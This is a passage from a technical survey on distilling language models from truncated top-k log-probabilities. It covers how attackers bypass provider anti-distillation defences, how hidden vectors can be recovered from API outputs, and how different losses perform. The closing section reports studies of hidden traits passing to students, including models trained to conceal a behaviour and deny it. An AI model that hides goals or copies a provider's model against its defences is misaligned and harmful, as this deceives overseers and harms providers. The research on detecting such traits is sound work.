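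On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, a 3-billion-parameter student scored 50.8% when trained on the original logits, 44.0% when trained on the altered ones, and 49.4% when trained only on the dataset's worked solutions. An attacker who had those solutions and noticed the defence would therefore lose only 1.4 points, or 3.2 compared with the best distillation method tested. The altered teacher's own score fell from 53.8% to 50.4%, so ordinary users would lose slightly more than that attacker. The defence also does not hide the width, because multiplying all the outputs by the same matrix cannot increase their rank.

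### Changing the text

Many attackers train only on text, so a provider has to change which tokens the model writes to hinder them. Antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, favours tokens that should make a stand-in student model worse. In the original tests on GSM8K, student accuracy fell by about 40% while the teacher's fell by 20%.

Libon and colleagues undid most of this with simple steps. Deleting repeated passages from the replies recovered much of the lost accuracy. Sending twice as many queries and asking again when an answer was wrong recovered almost all of it at the weaker settings. When they also made every reply begin with the word "First", which some APIs allow, students regained almost all of the lost accuracy at every setting that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. Legitimate users of a weakened model also have to repeat questions to get correct answers, so the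 provider cannot simply treat repeated questions as a sign of copying.

In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (October 2026), Dao, Nguyen and colleagues proposed logit adapters, small add-ons that correct a model's logits before it samples each token. Training the adapter in advance avoids running a second model during each reply. When the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was 79% to 80%, students averaged 47.7% with the adapter and 50.8% with antidistillation sampling. The adapter slowed the model by about 15%, from 828 to 708 tokens per second, while antidistillation sampling slowed it by 44% and used about twice as much memory.

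Dao and colleagues also tested an attacker who discards the 20% of replies that are least probable under the student's original model. The table shows student accuracy on GSM8K in single runs.

| Teacher's accuracy | Adapter | Adapter, after filtering | Antidistillation sampling | Antidistillation sampling, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 55.5% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| About 84% | 50.8% | 54.0% | 55.7% | 56.7% |
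| About 79% | 47.3% | 51.8% | 50.4% | 50.0% |
| About 65% | 34.2% | 44.6% | 38.6% | 41.3% |

Filtering removed the adapter's advantage at the two stronger settings, which also reduced accuracy the most for users. Users may also get poor explanations. In a check of 50 solutions from the model with the adapter, 36 had fully valid reasoning, compared with 31 of 50 under antidistillation sampling. The attacker in these tests saw only text, so it is unclear whether log-probabilities would help a student model or harm its training further.

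Other methods have similar problems. *DOGe* (2025), which retrains the teacher's last layer, includes an example in which the model mixes languages and writes meaningless reasoning before giving the right answer. *JudgeStealer* (2026), which copies a model's ability to grade answers, found that a defence of this type had little effect on its attack. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) had more success with style changes. These still harmed students after an older paraphrasing program reworded the replies.

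Withholding text can hinder distillation more than altering it. Jiang compared nine defences, using a teacher with 14 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion. Paraphrasing the replies had no consistent effect, and replacing 30% of them with wrong answers barely changed the student's mathematics and coding scores. Removing the step-by-step reasoning cut the student's score on MATH-500 from 67.8% to 31.4% but did not lower its coding score. This defence also deprives legitimate users of the explanation. OpenAI makes a similar trade-off by showing customers only summaries of its reasoning models' hidden work.

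## What k log-probabilities determine and what they leave open

An API's list of up to 20 log-probabilities gives the caller the probability of each returned token and the total probability of all the others, called the tail mass. No missing token can be more likely than the last one returned. If the 20th token has a probability of 0.1% and the tail mass is 5%, at least 50 missing tokens must share that 5%, but the list does not identify them.

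The size of the tail depends on the model and the text. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) measures it for five open models on 65,408 positions of training text.

| Model | Mean tail mass outside the top 64 | Mean tail mass outside the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.1% | 2.01% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4% | 0.97% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6.1% | 0.87% |
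| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.6% | 0.70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.8% | 0.55% |

With only 20 tokens, the tails would be larger. Tail mass also varies across positions. For Qwen3-4B, the median mass outside the top 1,024 tokens is 0.04%, far below the mean, so a minority of uncertain positions account for most of the tail mass. Mathematical reasoning is more predictable. In the *ResOPD* experiments (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the student assigned about 98.4% of its probability to the teacher's four most likely tokens.

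### How many values fix the whole distribution

A caller who knows the output layer W can try to calculate the missing probabilities. Write wᵢ for the row of W that belongs to token i, h for the unknown hidden vector, and r for one of the returned tokens, used as a reference. Subtracting log-probabilities cancels the softmax constant:

log pᵢ − log p_r = (wᵢ − w_r) · h

Each returned token other than r gives one linear equation, so k tokens give k − 1 equations. The hidden vector h has d unknown entries, so the caller can solve for it only if k is at least d + 1, the identifiability threshold, and d of the equations are independent. Multiplying W by h then gives every logit. A stolen copy of W in different coordinates works equally well.

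The toy model has d = 2, so its threshold is 3. "Sofa" is 1 below "mat" and "floor" is 2 below it, which gives

−0.5h₁ = −1 and −0.5h₁ − h₂ = −2

The solution is h = (2, 1), the true hidden vector. With "mat" and "sofa" alone, the caller learns that h₁ = 2 but can't determine h₂, because the gap between the two log-probabilities does not depend on h₂.

Absolute log-probabilities give the tail mass as well as the gaps, which adds one equation. In the toy model, this equation is enough to determine h₂. However, it is nonlinear and can have two solutions when k = d. At best it lowers the threshold by one, which makes no practical difference when the threshold is in the thousands.

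Khanbayov and Kurban tested the threshold on seven open models. They took the gaps between the top k log-probabilities, solved for the hidden vector (choosing the shortest one if more than one fitted), and rebuilt the distribution. The table shows the smallest k at which the median KL divergence from the true distribution, over 64 positions, was below 0.000001 nats.

| Teacher | Hidden dimension d | Smallest k | Threshold divided by an API's 20 |
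|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 2,049 | 102 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2,560 | 2,561 | 128 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3,840 | 3,841 | 192 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 205 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 4,097 | 205 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 5,121 | 256 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 410 |

At k = d, the two Llama models had tiny but nonzero errors that fell below the cutoff, so they seem to need one token fewer than the threshold of d + 1. The Gemma models were not tested with fewer than d + 1 tokens, so their results show that d + 1 is enough but not that fewer would fail. Choosing the tokens at random instead of taking the most likely ones gave the same threshold.

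A caller with slightly fewer than d log-probabilities loses very little accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error was only 0.0001 nats with 90% of d. But for Qwen3-1.7B, it was still 0.485 nats at k = 256. A caller that far below d would probably do better to ignore W and spread the known tail mass evenly over the missing tokens. With a mean tail mass of 3.6% outside the top 64, the average error would be at most 0.036 × ln(151,872) = 0.43 nats, using a quarter as many log-probabilities. So at k = 20, even a perfect copy of W adds almost nothing to the information in the list.

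Training can be useful far below the threshold at which exact calculation becomes possible. Khanbayov and Kurban list six distillation studies that used 10 to 128 tokens per position, 14 to 512 times fewer than their teachers' thresholds.

### A student that matches every ratio

Many distillation programs discard the tail mass even when they have it. They rescale the teacher's top k probabilities to add up to 1, do the same to the student's probabilities for those tokens, and minimise the KL divergence between the two, which is called the renormalised loss.

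Khanbayov and Kurban illustrate the problem using a vocabulary of twelve tokens and k = 4. The teacher gives the top four tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, and the other eight share 0.20. A student starts with the same distribution, and its logits for the top four tokens are then lowered by ln 6, or about 1.79. Their probabilities fall to 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and the tail mass triples to 0.60. When rescaled to sum to one, the teacher's and student's top four probabilities are both 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, so the renormalised loss is zero even though the full KL divergence is 0.335 nats.

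Their first theorem shows how much freedom this leaves. Let S be the set of k retained tokens, chosen by the teacher's probabilities. Let h now be the student's hidden vector, of length d′, and wᵢ the rows of the student's output layer. The rescaled probabilities depend only on gaps between the retained logits, so the renormalised loss L_S satisfies

L_S(h + η) = L_S(h)

for every direction η perpendicular to all the differences wᵢ − w_r with i in S. There are at least d′ − k + 1 independent directions of this kind. For a student with d′ = 2,048 and k = 20, that is 2,029 out of 2,048. The student's tail mass, m_q, generally does change along them, because its gradient is

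∇m_q = −m_q(1 − m_q)Δ_q

Δ_q is the average row of the retained tokens minus the average row of the tail tokens, with both averages weighted by the student's probabilities. Only directions perpendicular to Δ_q leave the tail mass unchanged to first order.

For example, suppose a student has the toy model's output layer and only "mat" and "sofa" are retained. Moving the student's hidden vector from (2, 1) to (2, 0) lowers both logits by 1. "Mat" still has 73% of the pair's probability, so the loss does not change, but the tail mass rises from 0.123 to 0.272.

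The second theorem gives the exact difference between the two gradients. With p for the teacher and q for the student,

∇KL(p ‖ q) = ∇L_S + (m_pΔ_p − m_qΔ_q)

where m_p is the teacher's tail mass and Δ_p is the same difference between average rows, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. Training on the renormalised loss uses the first term and never computes the bracket. For the toy student at (2, 0), with the teacher at (2, 1), the first term is zero and the bracket is (−0.073, −0.149). Training on the full loss moves the hidden vector against this gradient, back towards the teacher's. Training on the renormalised loss leaves it where it is.

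The theorems imply that this loss will not correct the tail mass, but not that the tail mass will grow. Khanbayov and Kurban trained Llama-3.2-1B on the top 256 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B. The teacher's tail mass was 2.2%. The student's rose from 5.0% to 7.8%, while a student trained on full distributions ended at 4.7%. Adding the usual loss on the real next word reduced the top-256 student's tail mass to 5.4%, so in practice much of the restraint on the tail comes from that second loss.

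*Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (Huang and Wei, 2026) explains why the tail can grow under the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is common in on-policy distillation and weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. The slopes for the retained logits sum to zero, and the slopes for the tail logits are all zero. If a student has retained logits of 4 and 0, and the teacher gives the second token the higher probability, a training step might change the logits to 3 and 1. Their total stays the same, but the sum of their exponentials falls from 55.6 to 22.8. If the tail tokens contribute 5 to the softmax sum, the tail mass therefore rises from 8% to 18%. When a student often gives the wrong token the highest probability, its tail mass will tend to grow.

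### Adding a bucket for everything else

An API customer has no need to rescale, because the list already gives the tail mass. To use it, split each tail probability into the tail mass times the token's share of the tail, and do the same for the retained tokens. The logarithms separate, and the full divergence becomes a sum of three parts:

KL(p ‖ q) = KL(masses) + (1 − m_p) KL(p_S ‖ q_S) + m_p KL(p_T ‖ q_T)

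The first part compares only how much probability each model puts inside and outside the top k. The second compares the rescaled probabilities of the retained tokens, and the third compares the rescaled probabilities within the tail, T. The renormalised loss contains only the middle comparison. A customer with absolute log-probabilities can compute the first two parts, which add up to

L_bucket = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) + m_p log(m_p / m_q), for i in S

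This is the ordinary KL divergence over k + 1 outcomes, with all the missing tokens grouped into one bucket. Anshumann and colleagues call this bucket a "ghost token". Huang and Wei use the same idea with the reverse KL divergence. *ReTaCo* (2026) gives the corresponding decomposition into masses and shares.

For the student whose tail mass tripled, the bucket loss is 0.8 × ln 2 − 0.2 × ln 3 = 0.335 nats, which is the entire error. Now suppose the teacher gives each of the eight tail tokens 0.025. A second student matches the top four probabilities and the tail mass exactly, but gives two of the tail tokens 0.07 each and the other six 0.01 each.

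| Student | Tail mass | Renormalised loss | Bucket loss | Full KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the teacher | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail mass tripled | 0.60 | 0 | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| Tail wrongly divided | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.086 |

The bucket loss cannot correct the second student, and Anshumann and colleagues use the loss's slopes to show why. For a retained token, the slope is qᵢ − pᵢ, the same as with the full distribution. For a tail token, it is qᵢ(1 − m_p/m_q), which is zero when the student's total tail mass m_q equals the teacher's, m_p. With the full distribution, the slopes would be +0.045 for the two overrated tokens and −0.015 for the other six.

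The bucket omits the term m_p KL(p_T ‖ q_T). This term is usually small when m_p is small, but *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a small tail mass does not guarantee this. If the teacher's tail mass of 1% belongs to a single token, and the student gives that token a millionth of its own tail mass, the omitted term is 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.14 nats. Such a token could matter a great deal if, for example, it started a rare but necessary command.

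### Losses without rescaling or a bucket

A program could also keep the top k terms of the KL divergence and drop the rest, without rescaling. Anshumann and colleagues proved that with KL(p ‖ q), the student minimises this unnormalised loss by moving its entire tail mass to the retained tokens rather than matching the teacher. In the twelve-token example, a perfect student has a loss of 0, but a student that gives the top four tokens 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 and the rest nothing has a lower loss of 0.8 × ln 0.8 ≈ −0.18.

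Minimizing the reverse divergence causes the opposite error, putting too much mass in the student's tail. Yang and colleagues proved that the minimum is at qᵢ = pᵢ/e for each retained token, so the optimal student in the example would have a tail mass of 1 − 0.8/e ≈ 0.71, compared with the teacher's 0.2.

A small correction fixes this without a bucket. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RP-OPSD*, use it to train a model on low-resolution images with the same model's high-resolution predictions as the teacher. For each retained token, they subtract the student's probability and add the teacher's:

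Σᵢ [qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ) − qᵢ + pᵢ], for i in S

The added terms sum to m_q − m_p, so the loss now penalises excess tail mass, and its minimum is at qᵢ = pᵢ. The penalty is weaker than in the bucket loss. For the student with tail mass 0.60, this loss is 0.12 nats, while the reverse bucket loss is 0.38 nats, which equals the full reverse divergence.

| Loss | Student's tail mass at the minimum (teacher: 0.20) | Effect on the distribution |
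|---|---|---|
| Renormalised | Any value | Ratios among the top four are correct |
| Unnormalised, KL(p ‖ q) | 0 | Top four are 25% too high |
| Unnormalised, KL(q ‖ p) | 0.71 | Top four are 63% too low |
| Unnormalised with correction | 0.20 | Top four are correct; tail division is open |
| Bucket | 0.20 | Top four are correct; tail division is open |
| Full distribution | 0.20 | Every token is correct |

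A customer who receives absolute log-probabilities therefore has little reason to use any of the first three. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes the bucket's advantage over rescaling as one additional degree of freedom, and the API already supplies the number the bucket requires.

### Sampling the tail

Random samples can supply, on average, the probabilities that a top-k list omits. Anshumann and colleagues replaced the list with 50 random draws from the teacher's distribution, which gave about 12 different tokens per position, and used their frequencies as the training target. Rare tokens seldom appear, but their average frequency matches their probability. In a model with 300 million parameters, the resulting gradient was 4 degrees from the full-distribution gradient. With a plain top-k target, the angle was 58 degrees for 12 tokens and 30 degrees for 300. Someone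 with the weights can make all 50 draws after computing the distribution once, whereas an API customer would have to pay for 50 samples at each position.

A customer who trains on the teacher's own replies already has one such draw at each position, the token that the teacher wrote. If that token, A, is outside the top k, the customer can add −log(q_A / m_q) to the bucket loss at that position. By the decomposition above, this makes the gradient correct on average, provided the teacher sampled at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff for unlikely tokens. The customer needs only the token's identity, so it does not matter that OpenAI's API returns −9999 in place of its log-probability. The correction is noisy because it applies at few positions, about one in 50 when the tail mass is 2%.

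On-policy distillation with the reverse divergence needs more. There the student writes the text, and the correction for a student token A in the tail is

log[(q_A / m_q) / (p_A / m_p)]

This includes the teacher's probability for A, which is missing from the top-k list in exactly these cases, though someone with the weights can read it. Huang and Wei proved that adding this term to their bucket loss gives the full reverse divergence on average, and that a suitable implementation also gives its gradient.

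Yang and colleagues studied how noisy such corrections are. An earlier method computed the retained tokens' contribution exactly and estimated the entire tail from random draws. In a reasoning text of 30,000 tokens, only 460 to 470 student tokens fell in the tail, and each caused a large jump in the gradient. ResOPD instead applies the bucket's gradient at every position and uses the draws only for the remainder. With four teacher tokens per position, it reduced the gradient's variance by 52% to 75% compared with using the student's sampled token alone, while the earlier method reduced it by 27% to 56%. In a separate comparison, Huang and Wei's correction had slightly more than half the variance of ResOPD.

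Someone with the weights can also avoid sampling. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend storing the teacher's final hidden vector and multiplying it by W during training, which reproduces the full distribution up to rounding. For Qwen3-8B, the vector takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 303,872 for all the logits and 1,536 for the top 256 tokens.

### From one position to many

Collecting more text does not help a caller reach the threshold, because each new position adds k − 1 equations but also a new hidden vector with d unknown entries. For a teacher of width 4,096, a thousand positions with 20 log-probabilities each give 19,000 equations in about 4.1 million unknowns.

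A student can still learn what the caller cannot calculate, because the hidden vectors are not independent. They all come from the network the student is learning to imitate. A token in the tail at one position may be among the top 20 in a similar sentence, and the student can apply what it learns there to the first position. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore apply their threshold only to what one observation reveals about the teacher's hidden vector.

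The first theorem also becomes weaker over many positions. The student uses the same output layer at every position, and a direction that leaves the loss unchanged at one may change it at another. In general, after about d′/(k − 1) positions, no direction leaves the loss unchanged at all of them. For a student of width 2,048 and k = 20, that is about 108 positions, less than a page of text. The second theorem still holds, because the gradients and the missing terms add up across positions.

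The effect of the missing terms on a real training run is harder to predict. Khanbayov and Kurban expected that, during long training, the gradient of the renormalised loss would fall to zero while the full gradient would level off above zero. Over 5,000 steps, the size of the renormalised gradient fell only from 0.162 to about 0.134, and the size of the full gradient rose from 0.152 to 0.173. The student never reached the minimum at which the missing terms would be the only error left.

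## Measured losses from distilling on top-k instead of the full distribution

Some students trained on a truncated list of log-probabilities have done slightly better than students trained on the full distribution, while others have done worse than students with no teacher. The result depends on the loss, on whether the student also trains on real next tokens, on how certain the teacher is, and on what the researchers measured. In every experiment in this section, the researchers had the teacher's weights, so they could score any text and read as many log-probabilities as they wanted. Their comparisons therefore isolate the effect of truncation from every other limit of an API.

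### The choice of loss

Anshumann and colleagues tested many small values of k. They trained 300-million-parameter students on web text, using the KL divergence from the top k probabilities of a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives each student's average loss on the real next token and its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and how often it is right.

| Training target | Loss on real text (nats) | Calibration error |
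|---|---|---|
| Real next token, no teacher | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 3 | 3.04 | 10.6% |
| Top 5 | 2.96 | 7.7% |
| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 25 | 2.82 | 3.2% |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top 100 | 2.77 | 1.1% |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Students trained on lists of up to 25 tokens predicted real text worse than a student trained without the teacher. At k = 5 the difference was 0.15 nats, more than twice the 0.06-nat gain from full distillation. The calibration errors suggest that the students did worse because this unnormalised loss made them overconfident in the listed tokens.

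A better training loss recovers part of the difference using the same top-k list. At k = 50, adding a bucket for the missing tokens lowered the loss on real text from 2.80 to 2.77 and the calibration error from 2.2% to 0.4%. Spreading the missing probability evenly over all the other tokens also corrected the calibration, but it raised the loss to 2.85 because the probabilities in a real tail are very uneven.

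The small number of values per position was not the main obstacle. Students trained on random draws from the teacher's distribution, with about 12 distinct tokens per position, reached a loss of 2.75, the same as students trained on the full distribution. With an average of only 2.4 distinct tokens, they reached 2.77, the same as students trained on the top 100 tokens.

The choice of loss function also matters when the student trains on text it writes itself. Yang and colleagues distilled Qwen3.5-27B into Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, using the teacher's four most likely tokens at each position. Before distillation, the student averaged 42.9% on four sets of problems, and the teacher averaged 74.0%. The student reached 44.8% with a reverse-KL loss restricted to the four tokens, 48.2% with a bucket loss, and 50.1% with ResOPD, which also corrects for the tail. No student was trained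 on the full distribution, so the results rank the losses but don't show how much truncation lowered the score.

### Mixing in ordinary training

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text. Their loss gives the teacher's signal a weight λ and ordinary next-token training a weight 1 − λ. At λ = 0.7, they found that training on the top 128 tokens was indistinguishable from training on the full distribution. Yet Khanbayov and Kurban cite the same study for a penalty of 0.11 nats at k = 128. The ordinary training in the loss, which many distillation programs also include, may explain why researchers cite the study on both sides of the argument about truncation.

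The two results are compatible if the 0.11 nats comes from pure distillation (λ = 1), the setting Busbridge and colleagues used in their main experiments. They found that λ = 1 did about as well as the best mixture when distilling on the full distribution. With a truncated list, ordinary training helps more because real text contains tail tokens that the list omits.

Suppose 5% of the teacher's probability lies outside the top-k list, and the teacher's probabilities match the real text exactly. A student trained only on an unnormalised top-k loss would do best by driving its tail mass to zero, which would make its loss on real tail tokens grow without limit. If ordinary training is mixed in with a weight of 0.3, the student's best tail mass is 1.6%, and its loss on real text is only about 0.025 nats higher than the teacher's. With a rescaled loss and the same mixture, this increase disappears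 in this ideal case, because the rescaled loss leaves the tail mass free for ordinary training to set correctly.

Mixing in ordinary training narrows the gap but does not close it. Khanbayov and Kurban's top-256 student trained this way still had a calibration error of 1.9%, compared with 1.3% for the full-distribution student.

Khanbayov and Kurban list two studies with k = 100 among those that found truncation harmless or beneficial. In *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2025), Peng, Lv and colleagues used the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4-9B as the teacher. At each position, they kept the most likely tokens until these covered 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of 100 tokens, and rescaled their probabilities. However, Anshumann and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that performance fell. Peng and colleagues also varied the temperature and how they mixed distillation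 with ordinary training, so their results may not support a single conclusion about truncation.

The other study, *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues, August 2026), used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher and kept its probabilities for the top 100 tokens without rescaling them. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, students trained on stored lists reached almost the same training loss as students trained with the teacher running alongside. Storing the lists therefore does no harm, but this result doesn't show that they are as good as the full distribution.

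Comparing training losses can mislead because each is an average over a different set of tokens. In an early run by Khanbayov and Kurban, the top-256 student had a lower training loss than the full-distribution student (0.328 against 0.348) but predicted new text less well.

### How certain the teacher is

Truncation removes little when the teacher puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. Khanbayov and Kurban measured the effect of truncation for several teachers with different tails, using perplexity (the exponential of the average loss on real text, so lower is better).

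In the main comparison, Llama-3.2-1B was distilled from Llama-3.1-8B for 500 steps. The student reached a perplexity of 12.150 when trained on the top 256 tokens and 11.656 when trained on the full distribution, a difference of about 0.04 nats per token. A further comparison, between the top 1,024 tokens and the full distribution, covered five other pairs of models.

| Teacher and student | Teacher's mean tail mass outside the top 1,024 | Perplexity with the top 1,024 | Perplexity with the full distribution |
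|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B to 1B | 2.01% | 15.417 | 14.275 |
| Llama-3.2-3B to 1B | 0.97% | 11.718 | 11.680 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B to 360M | 0.87% | 12.569 | 12.558 |
| Qwen3-1.7B to 0.6B | 0.70% | 18.336 | 18.615 |
| Qwen3-4B to 1.7B | 0.55% | 13.747 | 13.885 |

Using the full distribution helped most with the Gemma teacher, which has the largest tail, but gave slightly worse results than the top-k list with both Qwen3 teachers. The Qwen3 teachers' small tails explain why the full distribution didn't help much, but not why it did worse. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each result is an average over six runs that differed very little. Five pairs are too few to establish that tail mass causes the pattern.

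The loss was far larger in an experiment where the student generated the training text. Khanbayov and Kurban distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-0.6B using either the teacher's full distribution or only its top 100 tokens, with their probabilities rescaled. They split the positions in half by the entropy of the teacher's prediction and measured the full KL divergence between teacher and student on held-out text.

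| Positions | Top 100 (nats) | Full distribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher more certain | 0.451 | 0.418 |
| Teacher less certain | 4.030 | 0.595 |

At 4.030 nats, the student gives the teacher's tokens a geometric average of about 1/56 of the probability that the teacher gives them. A student distilled on the full distribution gives them a little more than half of the teacher's probability.

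This experiment combined the conditions in which truncation does the most harm. The loss was rescaled, the student did no ordinary training that could limit changes in its tail mass, and many positions had large tails. When Khanbayov and Kurban let the student's probabilities influence which tokens were on the list, the divergence at uncertain positions fell only to 3.523 nats. A bucket loss would have penalised the tail's growth directly, so these figures probably overstate the harm from truncation when one is used.

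Reasoning text is much more predictable. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (November 2026) reports measurements of Qwen3-4B at 905 million positions in worked reasoning. The 15 most likely tokens held at least 99% of the probability at 93.4% of positions, and at least 90% of it at 99.0% of positions. A top-20 list would therefore miss very little of the probability at most positions in such text.

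### What the score measures

The same paper reports that Qwen3-1.7B learned as well from the probabilities of the top 15 tokens as from those of all 151,936. The experiment used a rescaled loss without ordinary training and made one pass through 536,258 reasoning examples. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the student scored 47.7% with the top 15 and 47.4% with the full distribution. The results were similar when Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-4B, and when the training text contained answers without reasoning.

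The equal test scores are weaker evidence for truncation than they seem, because distillation didn't improve the student. Every distilled Qwen3-1.7B, including the one trained on the full distribution, scored below the original on MMLU-Pro, a drop the researchers attribute to the training text. Since full distillation produced no gain on this test, the scores can't show how much of a gain truncation would lose. The student's KL divergence from the full teacher also rose at the smallest values of k, so students with equal scores did not match the teacher equally closely.

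In one experiment, Anshumann and colleagues distilled Llama 3 8B into a 3-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens of web text and measured several kinds of score. The last two columns give the student's average score on standard benchmarks and a much larger model's rating of its written answers.

| Training target | Loss on real text (nats) | Calibration error | Benchmarks | Written answers |
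|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real next token, no teacher | 2.37 | 0.3% | 55.6 | 60.2 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 4.7% | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 1.8% | 57.1 | 60.6 |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.35 | 0.2% | 57.5 | 65.6 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 0.2% | 57.5 | 62.2 |

Distilling on the top 12 tokens gave about half the benefit of full distillation on benchmarks, but it did more harm than good as measured by loss, calibration or written answers. Benchmark scores often depend only on which of a few likely answers the student ranks highest, and a short list of tokens teaches that ranking well. The other measures also depend on how much probability the student gives to all other tokens.

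Results also depend on the subject tested. *Let the Data Decide* (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026) compared ordinary training with distillation on a rescaled top-k list. Ordinary training was better for hard reasoning and mathematics, while distillation was better for common sense, factual retrieval and reading comprehension. The best k also differed between tasks. Small lists often omitted the token that came next in the real text, while larger lists did so less often but gave the student a more diffuse target. Yuan and colleagues got the best overall results by using ordinary training for mathematics and code, and distillation for general text.

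Khanbayov and Kurban distilled on general web text, task instructions and tool-use conversations. In every setting they tried, the KL divergence kept falling as k rose to 4,096, but the gains beyond 1,024 were below 1%. The choice of models mattered more than k in these runs. When Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-0.6B, raising k from 64 to 1,024 lowered the divergence from 0.825 to 0.731 nats. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, the divergence was 0.430 nats at k = 64.

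### Rare tokens with large effects

An average can hide the loss of a single important token. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, studied a model that must choose between answering directly and calling an external tool, such as a search function. The model starts a call by writing a special token. They trained a Qwen3.5-9B student with two teachers of the same size, one specialised in tool calls and the other in direct answers. Each teacher supplied the rescaled probabilities of its top 32 tokens on the examples that suited it.

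On prompts that needed a direct answer, the answering teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability. The token that starts a tool call was in the top 32 for 0.4% of these prompts, and its typical rank was about 236. The student sometimes gave this token a substantial probability, but the loss could not correct that when the token was outside the top 32. The other teacher's top 32 did include it on prompts that needed a tool, so the student learned when to make calls but not when to avoid them. After training, it called a tool on 14.2% of the prompts that needed a direct answer.

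Shen and colleagues then added the missing token to the list, with the true probability from the answering teacher. Adding it only at the start of each reply hardly helped, because the student began with ordinary text and made the call later. Adding it at every position reduced unnecessary calls to 3.7%. Adding an unrelated token with a similar teacher probability instead changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the longer list alone did not explain the improvement.

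After the correction, the student made only 79.1% of the tool calls it should have made, down from 91.5%. Its ability to tell prompts that need a tool call from those that don't had barely changed, so the added token mainly made it less likely to call tools. The missing token therefore caused much of the unnecessary calling, but restoring it did not clearly improve the student overall.

A bucket loss would probably have supplied most of the same correction. Suppose the student gives the special token a probability of 0.10 and its other tail tokens a total of 0.0001, while the teacher's whole tail has a probability of 0.0001. The slope for the special token is about 0.10 with the full KL divergence, which pushes the token down strongly, and zero with a rescaled loss. With a bucket it is 0.10 × (1 − 0.0001/0.1001), or 0.0999. The bucket loss uses only the tail's total probability, so it can't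 single out the wrong token, but the student's total is about a thousand times too high and nearly all of the excess is on that token.

Missing tokens also caused problems in the reasoning experiments. Qwen3 models mark the start and end of their reasoning with special tokens. In early runs, students trained on small lists often failed to write the end marker and never finished reasoning. The researchers therefore added both markers to every Qwen3 list, so lists in the k = 15 experiment had up to 17 tokens.

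They also distilled a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano model into a 9-billion-parameter one. With 131 tokens, the student's MMLU-Pro score was within 0.4 points of the score with the full distribution. With 13 or 26 tokens, the students failed to write the closing marker, so the researchers could not score them. An API customer with a top-20 list cannot add a missing marker's value in this way.

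### Hidden traits

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody intended to teach. For example, a teacher that prefers a particular animal can pass that preference to a student through training text that never mentions the animal, an effect called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured how this effect varies with k in Pythia-160M, a small open model.

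Tang and her colleagues first trained a teacher on documents describing bears as the animal that people love most. The student then wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the researchers removed any that mentioned bears. The student trained on the teacher's top k probabilities for the remaining continuations, using an unnormalised loss. They measured transfer as the rise in the student's probability of naming a bear as its favourite animal, compared with a student whose teacher had no such preference.

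The preference transferred at every reported value of k. Transfer was strongest when k was between 5 and 30, and stronger there than with the full vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The results exclude k = 1 because those students had become very bad at predicting text, with a perplexity more than five times that of the untrained student.

Most of the transfer at k = 10 came directly from the teacher's probabilities for animal names. The preference made the teacher place bear-related words in its top 10 more than a hundred times as often, even though the text didn't mention bears. When Tang and colleagues removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, transfer fell sharply but did not disappear. A short unnormalised list may strengthen the effect because it teaches the student inflated probabilities for the listed tokens. The experiment used simple preferences and a very small model, so transfer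 may peak at a different k for other traits or larger models.

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used top-20 lists to test whether a student would reveal traits its teacher concealed. Their teachers were 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with a different hidden behaviour, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Earlier researchers had trained these models to deny the behaviour when asked.

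Prasanna and colleagues collected each teacher's replies to general chat questions and the 20 most likely tokens at each position. They trained the original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on this data with a bucket loss, then asked the student about its goals. The table gives the average share of answers in which the student admitted the habit, under three system prompts.

| System prompt | Teachers | Students |
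|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4% | 16% |
| Asks for honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Asks directly about a hidden goal | 22% | 65% |

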